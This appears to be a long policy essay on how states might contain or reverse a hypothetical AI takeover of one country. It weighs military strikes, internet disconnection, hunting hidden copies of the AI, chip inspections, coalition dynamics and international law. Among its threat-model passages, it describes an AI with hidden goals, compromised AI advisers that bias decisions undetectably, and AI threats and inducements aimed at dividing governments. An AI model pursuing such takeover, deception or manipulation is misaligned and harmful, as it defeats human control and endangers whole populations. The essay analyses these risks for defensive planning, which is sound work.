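None of these wars involved an automated army. Human pilots steer most of the small attack drones in Ukraine through a video link, though some drones can follow a target by themselves for the last few hundred metres if jamming cuts the link. The standard Shahed flies without a pilot to coordinates that someone entered before launch, so it makes few decisions. Ukraine said that each of the 117 drones in Operation Spider's Web had its own pilot and that software could take over when the signal failed. People also loaded, launched and repaired all of these weapons.

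Air defence has long been highly automated because crews may have less than a minute to respond. A Patriot battery can detect, classify and fire at a target with little human involvement, though a crew supervises it. In 2003 Patriot batteries in Iraq mistook a British jet and an American one for missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. Air defence systems provide good evidence that machines can react fast enough to fight, but there is very little evidence that machines could supply and command themselves through a long war.

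### The weaknesses of an automated army

Machines that depend on radio links are vulnerable to jamming. Russian and Ukrainian forces jam each other's drones so heavily that both have turned to drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which can't be jammed but limits their range. The AI could instead put a small model inside each weapon. Its forces would then need fewer messages, but they would coordinate less well, and the small models making the decisions would be less capable than the AI.

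Automated forces would also need electricity and spare parts, many of which State A imports. A small battery-powered drone typically flies for less than an hour, and ground robots can't live off the land as guerrillas do. Attackers could target charging stations, repair shops and the trucks between them, which are easier to find than dispersed weapons. The AI could stockpile in advance, so shortages would probably matter more in the second year of a war than in the first week.

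The most promising weakness is a software flaw shared by every robot. Forethought identified this danger in relying on a single AI supplier. During the 1991 war, a rounding error in the Patriot system's clock grew with each hour of continuous operation. After one battery had run for about 100 hours, its radar searched the wrong part of the sky for an incoming Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide.

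Attackers who captured a few of State A's robots might find such a flaw and disable thousands at once. But the AI could also study captured machines, and it could correct its own software much faster than a human army does. The repaired Patriot software reached the American base the day after the missile hit. An AI might send a correction to its whole force within minutes if its communications still worked. The attackers would therefore do best to save a flaw until they could jam the network and exploit the failure immediately.

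Automated defences would make an invasion slower and more expensive, but they don't look unbeatable while State A has so much less industry than its opponents. The attackers could also send machines. The attack would be much harder if State A had years to build up or the intervening states could use only a small part of their resources.

### The record of air power alone

Governments might hope to avoid the heavy losses of an invasion by attacking only from the air. In *Israel’s Futile Air War*, Pape (2025) argued that no country had ever toppled a government and eliminated its main military capability with air power alone. He wrote this during Israel's twelve-day campaign against Iran in June 2025, which the Iranian government survived. In March 2026 he told CBS News that states had tried to topple regimes this way for over a century and "it has never worked". In *The Regime Change Temptation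 in Venezuela*, Downes and O’Rourke (2025) make the narrower claim that the United States has never ousted a foreign leader through air power alone.

| Campaign | Forces on the ground | What happened to the ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Yugoslavia, 1999 | Kosovo Albanian rebels, but no NATO troops | Slobodan Milošević gave up control of Kosovo and lost power over a year later |
| Afghanistan, 2001 | American special forces, CIA officers and Afghan fighters | The Taliban lost power |
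| Libya, 2011 | Libyan rebels | Muammar Gaddafi lost power and his life |
| Iran, June 2025 | Israeli agents, but no army | The government survived |
| Venezuela, January 2026 | American troops in a raid | The Americans captured Nicolás Maduro, and his vice-president took over |
| Iran, from February 2026 | No army in the first week | The strikes killed Ali Khamenei, but the military and clergy stayed in control |

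Yugoslavia comes closest to being an exception. Owen notes that the 78-day bombing campaign helped bring Milošević down, but that elections and a popular uprising removed him. NATO had not been trying to overthrow him. Talmadge writes in *After the strike* that NATO used roughly ten times as many aircraft as it first forecast, for about ten times as long. The Stimson Center points out that NATO aircraft did not overthrow Gaddafi in Libya by themselves.

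Bombing is supposed to work by killing the ruler, cutting him off from his troops, or provoking a coup or an uprising. Downes and O'Rourke think all of these are unlikely, because leaders are hard to find and have many ways to communicate, officers rarely stage a coup while a foreign enemy is attacking, and civilians can't easily organise a revolt under bombardment. *The Air Power Illusion*, from Pape's newsletter, says regimes collapse when insiders begin to defect because they have concluded the ruler can no longer protect them.

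That mechanism would be missing in State A, which has no insiders to defect. But an AI can't run without chips, whereas Khamenei's officials could go on governing from basements with telephones and paper. If bombing destroyed nearly all of State A's computing, it could disable the ruler without changing anyone's mind. The historical record is therefore weaker evidence against bombing an AI ruler than it first appears. It does suggest that attackers tend to overestimate how quickly bombing will work. Success in State A would also require hitting almost all of the computing.

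### Removing a leader when the ruler is software

The two leaders whom foreign forces removed in early 2026 had very different successors. American forces bombed targets in Venezuela and captured Maduro early on 3 January. Venezuela's supreme court ordered his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, to take over two days later. Caracol Radio's *¿Qué se sabe de las elecciones presidenciales en Venezuela?* (2026) reported in late November that she had governed for almost eleven months without setting an election date. An article in Foreign Affairs says the United States left Maduro's coercive apparatus in place. Within days of the raid, Downes suggested that it might turn out to be more a decapitation than a full change of regime, according to Defense Priorities' *Trump’s new imperialism recalls a dark period of U.S.-led regime change* (2026).

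*Killing the Leader, Not the Regime* (Rajan, 2026) recounts how the United States and Israel killed Iran's supreme leader, Khamenei, and several other high-ranking officials on 28 February, the first day of their campaign. A week later, CBS News put the number of top officials killed in the dozens, but the military and senior clerics still held power and Iran was still firing missiles. Reason (2026) argues that Rodríguez gave in because she had more to gain by doing so, and that Iran's leaders, weighing their own gains and losses in the same way, would choose to fight on.

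Removing Maduro got results because his successor had something to gain by cooperating, but State A would have no such successor. If commandos captured the figurehead president, the AI could replace him with another official or a simulation, and nothing in the government would change. Foreign states could at least question him, and if the AI had denied ruling the country, its denial would become less believable.

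Destroying the data centre running the AI wouldn't necessarily remove it from power either. Vox points out that commercial models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres. Another copy of the AI would have the same goals and abilities, so attackers could expect neither a weaker successor nor the more hard-line kind that Pape warned bombing might produce in Iran.

An AI might still let only one central system approve major orders, perhaps with a secret digital key, to keep its copies from diverging or disobeying. Attackers who destroyed that system or stole the key might paralyse the rest, or even order the machines to stand down. The AI could avoid this by giving many copies full authority, but it would then have to trust all of them. Foreign intelligence services would need to find out which arrangement it used, or they could attack the wrong target.

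### Options against an AI that has spread worldwide

The most detailed study of fighting a hostile AI, Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (RAND, 2025), covers a harder case than a takeover confined to one state. It examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice against an AI that had spread around the world and threatened human survival. Vermeer considers electromagnetic pulses, an internet shutdown, and the use of other AI systems, and concludes that none of them is likely to be reliable.

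A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse whose fastest part can damage electronics. At the benchmark peak of 50,000 volts per metre, this part induces 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna, which could destroy small components. The pulse generally reaches full strength on the ground only if the explosion is less than 100 kilometres up. It then covers more than a million square kilometres but exceeds 75 percent of its peak strength over only about 100,000. From this, Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Attackers would also have to space out the explosions so that the atmosphere could recover between them.

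Nobody knows how much damage the electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions would do to a data centre. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the field about tenfold, and large computing facilities may have similar shielding. Power lines are more vulnerable, so the pulse might stop the AI by cutting off its electricity. It would also cripple the equipment people needed to fight back, while shielded robots might keep working. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for a first strike.

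Shutting down the internet would be less violent but very hard. Networks use the border gateway protocol to share routes for traffic. The largest network companies could make nearly the whole internet unreachable by withdrawing their routes, but most of these companies are probably outside the United States. The domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses, looks easier to control because American organisations run most of its root servers, the machines at the top of the system. But local copies of the records would keep most lookups working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

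Anyone trying to physically disconnect the internet would face more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchange points and some key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. Satellites and private links would still work. All of these methods could slow or contain the AI, but someone would then have to eradicate it without using the internet to coordinate.

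Vermeer considers using other AI systems against the hostile AI more promising, though highly speculative. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto computers and use up processing power the hostile AI needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would find the hostile AI and delete it. To win, such a system might need as much independence as its target, and humans might then lose control of it too. Its main advantage would be access to whole data centres, whereas the hostile AI would have to steal computing power wherever it could.

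### Local options in a confined takeover

The AI in State A already owns data centres, so a hunter/killer system would have less of an advantage there. The intervening states would still have nine times as much computing power, which they could use to look for weaknesses in State A's networks. But they would have to break into systems that the AI had built to resist attack, and a failed attempt might show the AI which weaknesses to repair.

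In other ways, a confined takeover is easier to fight. Vermeer left out local measures, such as cutting power to data centres or dividing networks, because he was looking for options with global reach. He also set aside missile strikes and high-powered microwave weapons, which would be hard to use on that scale. All become possible if the AI's main computers are in one country. Vermeer says that where attackers can identify specific targets, options that do less collateral damage would probably be better than an electromagnetic pulse.

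By his figures, about five detonations could cover a country of 500,000 square kilometres, slightly smaller than France, with a strong pulse. That would still be a nuclear attack on a nuclear-armed opponent. It would also cut off power to the people it was meant to free, and the weaker part of the pulse would reach neighbouring countries. Precise conventional strikes on power lines and cooling plants would make more sense.

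Cutting State A off from the internet also looks far easier than shutting the internet down everywhere. In January 2011 the Egyptian government took almost the whole country offline in less than an hour by getting its internet providers to withdraw their routes. Outsiders couldn't give orders to State A's providers, but they could refuse its traffic, cut its undersea cables and deny it satellite service. Any neighbour that stayed out of the coalition could leave a connection open. Disconnection would also cut off people inside State A who were sending information abroad, so the intervening states would want to give them another way to communicate first.

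### What usually follows a forced change of regime

Research on *foreign-imposed regime change*, in which one state removes another's government or leader, suggests that the aftermath is often worse than the intervener expected. Al Majalla's *American-led regime change is usually disastrous* reports Downes's count of about 120 leaders whom foreigners forced from power between 1816 and 2011. The United States was responsible for nearly a third.

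In *Forced to Be Free?*, Monten and Downes (2013) studied 70 cases of foreign-imposed regime change from the twentieth century. They found that interveners who sponsored elections and other democratic reforms had little success in making a country democratic unless it was already economically developed, fairly homogeneous and experienced in representative government. West Germany and Japan met these conditions reasonably well after 1945. The Belfer Center's summary of their research, *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy*, adds that removing a leader but leaving his institutions intact is the approach least likely to produce democracy.

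More than 40 percent of states that undergo foreign-imposed regime change have a civil war within ten years, according to *Regime Change Doesn't Work*, Bunk's excerpt from an article by Downes. Downes and O'Rourke find that rivals later remove nearly half of externally imposed leaders by force. Intervention may not have caused all of this violence, since interveners often choose countries that are already unstable.

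Covert methods have an even weaker record of removing governments. O'Rourke identified 64 covert American attempts during the Cold War, and told Book Club with Jeffrey Sachs that 25 of them, or 39 percent, brought American-backed forces to power. Support for foreign dissidents toppled the government only about a tenth of the time. Coups succeeded more often, but State A's automated army would rule them out.

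Reversing the takeover requires a human government but not a democratic one, which is a lower standard than most of this research uses. An army officer who took power in State A would have reversed the takeover even if he never held an election, as long as humans could remove him by ordinary means. A civil war would be more dangerous than usual, however, because a losing faction might switch a surviving copy of the AI back on, believing it could control the system this time.

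Iraq shows how an intervener can create this kind of danger. In 2003 the American administrator, Paul Bremer, removed senior members of the ruling Baath Party from the ministries, hospitals and schools. He also disbanded the army. According to Fortune (2026), about 400,000 soldiers went home with their weapons and without pay, which gave the insurgency its recruits. In State A, shutting down the AI would remove far more of the administration than Bremer did, and in a single day. The idle robots would not join an insurgency by themselves, but anyone who could restart them would have an army, so the occupiers would need to secure the depots as urgently as the server halls.

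### How anyone could verify a reversal

The intervening states could never prove that they had found every copy of the AI. They could estimate how many they had missed with a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose two teams search State A separately. The first finds 40 hidden copies and the second finds 30, of which 24 were also on the first team's list. The estimated total is

40 × 30 ÷ 24 = 50

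Between them, the teams have found 46 different copies, so about four are probably still missing. This estimate assumes that every copy is equally easy to find. An AI would hide some copies much better than others, and both teams might miss those, so the true number missing would probably be higher.

Several years without any sign of the AI would provide only limited reassurance. If there is a 50 percent chance that at least one copy survives, and a surviving copy has a 20 percent chance of revealing itself each year, then after five years without any sign, the chance that a copy survives is still about 25 percent. The absence of signs would be even weaker evidence if the AI could choose to wait.

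Controlling the chips would therefore be more practical than hunting for every disk, since a copy can do nothing until it has hundreds of chips to run on. Inspectors could compare the chips they found with foreign sales records and the factories' own books. International inspectors similarly used production records to check that none of the uranium was missing in South Africa, which announced in 1993 that it had built and dismantled six nuclear weapons. But South Africa cooperated, while the AI would probably have falsified State A's records. Inspectors would also have to watch for smaller versions of the AI that could run on ordinary computers, and other governments would have to search for copies on servers abroad.

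After finding the copies, the intervening states would still have to decide who governs. MercoPress' *Soy la persona adecuada* (2026) reported that Rodríguez defended her position in October 2026 by saying that only someone who knew the Venezuelan state from the inside could lead the transition. In a fully automated state, only the AI would have that knowledge. The intervening states would have to assemble a government from retired officials, local engineers and exiles, and train many of them before the attack. They should be careful about the exiles' advice. Downes and O'Rourke note that the Bush administration believed Ahmed Chalabi, a prominent Iraqi exile, when he promised that all would be well after Saddam Hussein fell.

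The new government might need AI at first to keep the power stations and hospitals running. It would be safest to use systems from developers whose work the old AI had never touched, and to have people practise switching them off. Outsiders could reasonably treat the takeover as reversed once inspectors had accounted for nearly all the advanced chips, and human officials had run the army, the police and essential services for several months without the old AI, using information they could check for themselves. Outsiders would still have to inspect for many years, and the new government might eventually ask them to leave.

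## Whether other states would stay independent and act together

An embargo, an invasion and years of inspections would all require several governments to keep control of their own computers and cooperate with one another. The AI in State A therefore has good reason to undermine their independence and their unity. Shulman has described how an AI might play governments off against each other. Applying his account to State A is an inference, and so is applying research on alliances, sanctions and international law.

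### What the intervening states might share with State A

The AI in State A may well have started as a model developed in another country. If the model already had its hidden goals when State A imported it, every other government that installed the same model also has an AI with those goals.

A government that trained its own model could still inherit the fault if its training data came from a faulty model. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues made a model favour owls, had it generate lists of numbers, and trained a second model on those lists. The second model came to favour owls too, although the lists never mentioned them. The effect generally disappeared when the two models were built on different base models, so governments have a reason not to all rely on the same one.

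The AI could break into other states' systems through shared software and cloud services, even if those states used different AI models. In 2020 Russian hackers hid malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, an American company whose software monitors computer networks. About 18,000 customers installed the update, including several US government departments, and months passed before a security company noticed. Three American companies sell well over half of the world's cloud computing, so a similar breach at one of them could reach many governments at once.

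If the AI could shut down a share *x* of its opponents' 90 percent of the world's AI computing, they would keep their lead over State A's 10 percent until *x* reached 89 percent. If it could take over that share and use it, the two sides would be level when

90 × (1 − x) = 10 + 90x

which gives x = 44 percent. A nine-to-one lead would therefore disappear if slightly less than half of the intervening states' computing changed sides.

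Other states could also depend on State A, or on each other, for materials. China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, which uses them in chips and defence systems. It has suspended that ban until 27 January 2027, but according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), a separate ban on exports for American military use remains in force. If both countries joined a coalition against State A, China would be withholding materials that the United States needed for its weapons.

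Computing could also become more concentrated. In November 2026 President Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). If he enforces this, countries with little computing of their own will have to rent more of it in the United States or turn to another supplier such as China. A coalition of 30 governments might then have only two or three members with substantial independent computing capacity.

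### What a compromised adviser or weapon would do

Governments have relied on a compromised supplier for decades without knowing it. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. The machines worked, but the two agencies could read many of the messages. Argentina used the machines during the Falklands War in 1982, and the Americans passed military secrets from its messages to Britain.

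A compromised AI adviser could eavesdrop and also weaken a state's response in ways that would not look like sabotage. It could describe the signs of a takeover as signs of a purge, recommend another month of study, or leave a bunker off a target list. Even a small bias could affect the decision. If an adviser persuaded analysts to put the chance of a takeover at 10 percent instead of 29, a response would have to prevent nearly three times as much harm to be justified.

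A compromised weapon would be most useful to the AI if it worked normally until the war began. Tests would not reveal the fault, and commanders would discover it only when their interceptors failed to fire at incoming drones.

Before a crisis, governments could test how much they depend on AI and foreign cloud services by running their ministries and armed forces without them for a week. They could also have people examine some raw evidence without an AI summary. Both would be slow and unpopular, and officials who had worked with AI for years might no longer be able to do the work without it.

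### The dilemma of catching up

The intervening states risk being outgrown if they refuse to automate, and risk losing control, as State A did, if they automate fully. Arguments for keeping up are already common. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Leaders facing State A could make the same argument with more justification.

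Suppose ten states automate fully, and each has a 5 percent chance of losing control. If they use unrelated systems and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one more takeover is about 40 percent (1 − 0.95^10). If all ten use the same system, and it fails either everywhere or nowhere, the chance is only 5 percent, but a failure would leave nobody to respond. Separate systems look like the better choice, even though they make at least one failure much more likely.

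Alternatively, only two states could automate, which would reduce the chance of a further takeover to about 10 percent. The other eight would then depend on those two for protection and might fear them.

A partial solution is for the intervening states to use AI heavily where people can check the results, such as in designing factories or finding software flaws, and to keep humans in charge of weapons and supply. They would grow somewhat more slowly, but their lead in output gives them room to do so. This approach becomes harder to sustain as State A catches up, which is when governments will be most tempted to remove the remaining checks.

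### Offers and threats

Shulman told Patel that countries behind in AI might trade a great deal for access to the best systems. An AI could offer an isolated government such as North Korea's, or a great power such as China or Russia, technology to catch up in exchange for workers, buildings and server farms that the AI would control. Some benefits would be immediate and easy to verify, which would help overcome distrust. The AI could add that refusing would achieve little, because the leading powers would press ahead anyway or another government would take the deal.

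Patel hoped that no government would be foolish enough to help an AI build robot armies, though he could imagine an AI pretending to be a criminal group that needed servers. Shulman replied that the AI could argue, perhaps with some truth, that it had never elected the officials it was supposed to obey, that it wasn't hostile to humanity, and that it would give up little by treating its partners well afterwards.

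The AI in State A could offer other countries ordinary trade deals, signed by a president whom their governments already recognise. A poor country might accept cheap medical systems or power stations without thinking of itself as anyone's ally. The AI would do best to offer services that ran on its own servers, because it could later withdraw them from any country that joined the embargo.

Threats could divide governments too. Shulman suggests that an AI with access to enough private data could know where a leader was and threaten to have him killed that day. It could also promise to spare a particular country from attack. With 100 warheads, State A cannot threaten to destroy every member of a large coalition. But it could threaten to fire all 100 at whichever member attacked first, so each government would want another to go first.

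Shulman notes that people resist persuasion, and he doesn't treat any of these methods as a "magic weapon". Threats against a leader would also work less well where a cabinet or legislature could keep governing without that leader. But the AI needs only a few governments to give in, especially if their countries make chips or control a border.

### Two conquests that relied on division

Shulman illustrates how far alliances could take an AI with an analogy he credits to an OpenAI employee. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, far too few to defeat the Aztec empire. Superior weapons let the Spaniards win local battles, and peoples who resented the Aztecs joined them. Most of the army that took the capital in 1521 was local. The Spaniards gradually subjugated their allies as well. Patel adds that the East India Company expanded in India by siding with one kingdom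 against another.

Shulman thinks an AI might need fewer allies than Cortés did, because it could quickly make each one stronger. It would improve an ally's existing weapons through better targeting and analysis of sensor data, and it could disable the weapons of the ally's opponents with cyberattacks. The ally might soon be too dangerous to attack, and could then build new industry safely.

The analogy with Cortés has limits. Smallpox killed a large part of the Aztec population, including an emperor, during the war. Cortés also received reinforcements from overseas, whereas a confined AI has no second country to draw on. The intervening states may have AI as good as State A's, and their leaders know how such alliances have ended. But that knowledge may not deter them from allying with the AI. Cortés's main allies, the Tlaxcalans, kept special privileges under Spanish rule for generations,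 and a leader who expects to be in office for five years might accept similar terms.

The rise of Qin in ancient China is a closer match, because Qin was one of seven states and its rivals repeatedly formed alliances against it. According to the traditional account, in 313 BC the Qin envoy Zhang Yi promised the state of Chu 600 *li* of land if it broke with its ally Qi. After Chu did so, Zhang Yi claimed he had promised only six. Qin later bribed ministers in Qi to keep their state out of the fighting while Qin conquered the other five. Qi's leaders knew what Qin was doing but preferred to stay at peace for as long as they could, and Qi surrendered in 221 BC with little resistance.

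### Why each state might leave the work to others

Suppose ten states are each 30 units better off if the AI is removed, and removing it takes 100 units in total. Together they gain 300, so acting is worthwhile. If they share the burden equally, each contributes 10 and is 20 better off. But a state that stays out while the others act gains the full 30, and if every government stays out for this reason, nobody removes the AI.

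A large state might act alone if success were worth more than 100 units to it. Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser argued in 1966 that this is why an alliance's largest members tend to carry more than their share. In State A's case, a great power might therefore lead while smaller countries contributed little, but the great power would also be the obvious target for the 100 warheads.

Research on *balancing*, in which states join forces against a dangerous power, gives only moderate grounds for optimism. In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), Stephen Walt argued that states respond to threats, which depend on a country's total power, nearness, offensive weapons and apparent intentions. He found that states usually balance, but that weak ones are more likely to side with the threatening power, particularly if no allies are available. State A's small neighbours would be in that position. The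 AI could also do a lot to make its intentions look peaceful. A 2007 study of balancing over several thousand years, by Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, found that balanced and unbalanced distributions of power were roughly equally common.

States may also fear the intervener more than the regime it removes. Few regimes have been worse than the Khmer Rouge, yet its removal by Vietnam in 1979 divided other governments. China then attacked Vietnam, and many countries treated Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia as an expansion of Soviet influence. The Khmer Rouge held Cambodia's seat at the United Nations through the 1980s, later in coalition with other exiles.

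Whoever conquered State A would gain territory, factories and perhaps a working copy of the AI. A rival might find that more alarming than an AI that had stayed inside State A's borders for years. The intervening states could reduce this fear by agreeing in advance that inspectors from rival countries would enter the server halls together, and that nobody would keep the AI's weights.

Governments would find an embargo easier to join than a war, but they would still be tempted to leave it. Lisa Martin's *Coercive Cooperation* (1992) found that other states are more likely to join sanctions if the leading state accepts significant costs and works through an international institution. In research published in 2000, Daniel Drezner attributed much of the difficulty in maintaining sanctions to members that join and then stop cooperating, and found that support from an international organisation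 helps prevent this.

As more states stop selling to State A, the rest are more tempted to sell, because State A will pay them more. During the Cold War, Western countries coordinated controls on technology exports to the Soviet bloc, but a Japanese company and a Norwegian one still sold the Soviet Union equipment that helped it make quieter submarine propellers. Members of a coalition can also demand concessions for their votes. In 2022 Hungary held up a European Union ban on Russian oil until the others exempted oil delivered by pipeline.

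These problems are smaller when only a few countries need to cooperate. If each member has a 5 percent chance of leaving in any year, ten members have an 8 percent chance (0.95^50) of all remaining after five years, while three members have a 46 percent chance. An embargo limited to chips and chipmaking machines, which few countries make, is therefore more likely to last than one that needs every country to take part.

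### What international law would permit

The UN Charter generally forbids states from using force against each other. Lawyers agree on the main exceptions but disagree about how far they extend, and no court has considered a government controlled by an AI.

| Route | Settled law | What remains open to argument |
|---|---|---|
| Self-defence | A state may use necessary and proportionate force against an armed attack, and others may help if it asks | Whether it may strike before an attack, and which cyberattacks count |
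| Security Council authorisation | The Council may order sanctions or authorise force if nine of its 15 members agree and no permanent member vetoes it | Whether a takeover that has harmed nobody abroad threatens international peace |
| Invitation | A state's government may invite foreign troops in | Who can give the invitation if an AI controls the government |
| Rescue of the population | The Council may authorise force to protect civilians | Whether states may do so without the Council |

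Self-defence would cover a response to an invasion by State A, but it is a poor fit for a takeover confined within State A's borders. Many lawyers accept the use of force against an imminent attack, but far fewer accept it against a danger that may arise years later. When Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and called it self-defence, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. Governments might argue that if they wait, they will have no later chance to stop the AI, but that is more an argument for changing the law than an interpretation of it.

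The Council could accept that argument, since it has wide discretion to decide what threatens peace. But any of its five permanent members could veto the decision, perhaps because it traded with State A or distrusted the intervener. A permanent member can also veto force against itself, so an AI that captured one of the five could stop the Council from authorizing force against that state. The General Assembly can recommend action when the Council is deadlocked, but its recommendations aren't binding, and whether they can make force lawful is disputed.

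The most unusual legal question is whether the figurehead still represents State A. States usually deal with whoever controls a country. In a 1923 arbitration between Britain and Costa Rica, William Howard Taft, the American chief justice, ruled that Federico Tinoco's regime had been Costa Rica's government because it controlled the country, although Britain had never recognised it. By that test, an AI's government might qualify. The opposing argument is that governments act through people who can consent and bear responsibility, and that a president who signs whatever a machine gives him does neither. A treaty signed under threats to a state's representative has no legal effect, but this rule helps little if the AI deceived him instead.

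Outsiders might recognise a human government in exile and act at its invitation. In January 2017 Adama Barrow, the winner of The Gambia's presidential election, was sworn in at the country's embassy in Senegal because the defeated president refused to leave. West African troops entered The Gambia with Barrow's consent, and the defeated president went into exile two days later. The Security Council had supported the regional organisation's political efforts without authorising force. An autocracy is unlikely to have a rival leader with a claim comparable to Barrow's, which rested on an internationally accepted election result, and an intervening state could easily invent a claimant.

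Refusing to sell chips needs much less legal justification, because states are generally free to restrict exports unless a treaty forbids it. Containment is therefore easier to justify legally than reversing the takeover, and the nuclear danger is another reason to prefer it.

### The US–China channel

The most relevant coordination so far is between the United States and China. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two countries agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The White House described the agreement similarly but called the technology "Super Intelligence" in a fact sheet quoted in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

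The US and Chinese governments had not publicly settled how their AI incident channel would work. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo said that both would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling the other side. He thought an AI agent breaking into computers in either country was a likely trigger. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said that an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quoted the investor Stephen Wu, who told AFP that the real questions were what counted as an incident and "who sits at each end". If an AI had captured one of the two governments, it could be answering the other government's messages.

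Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ reported that he gave no details. Bessent said they had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. That could make it harder for an AI to start a war, though it would not stop AI from choosing the information the human relied on. At the same summit, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

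The Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the next round of the US–China AI dialogue was due on 27 November. The Chinese state-media account 玉渊谭天 had suggested in a commentary, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, that the talks might define serious loss of control, set deadlines for reporting runaway models, and bring in more countries. China and Australia also agreed in November to hold their own AI dialogue, according to UDN's *大陸澳洲共建AI對話機制 將針對安全、治理和應用交換意見*.

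None of these arrangements commits anyone to act against an AI that takes over a third country. The channel could still carry evidence about State A between two governments that might otherwise suspect each other. Their militaries already hold crisis-communication talks. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* reports one such meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November.

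Rivalry between the United States and China limits how much further their cooperation is likely to go. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, told a panel that September's modest results might be close to the most the relationship could support, VOA reported. Kyle Chan of Brookings considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

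### Proposals for shared monitoring and control

Some researchers want much closer cooperation before any takeover. Haydn Belfield proposes an international agency to evaluate advanced models, and an agreement under which only countries that accept oversight would get access to the best chips. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) would let only one multinational body develop the most advanced AI. Other proposals would extend MAIM to many states by putting most advanced computing in a few shared facilities and letting each member halt dangerous work there.

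In a confined takeover, it would help most if other states already knew where State A's chips were and had agreed when to cut off the supply. Monitoring would not be foolproof. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons. Monitoring might also miss a government that put an existing model in charge of its army.

Giving every member a halt switch would protect them if an AI captured the central body, but any captured member could then shut down everyone else's computing. If each of ten members had an independent 5 percent chance of being captured, the AI would have a 40 percent chance of controlling at least one switch. Requiring any two members to agree to a halt would reduce the chance that captured governments could order one to about 9 percent. However, a single government with good evidence of a takeover would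 then have to persuade another before it could stop the machines.
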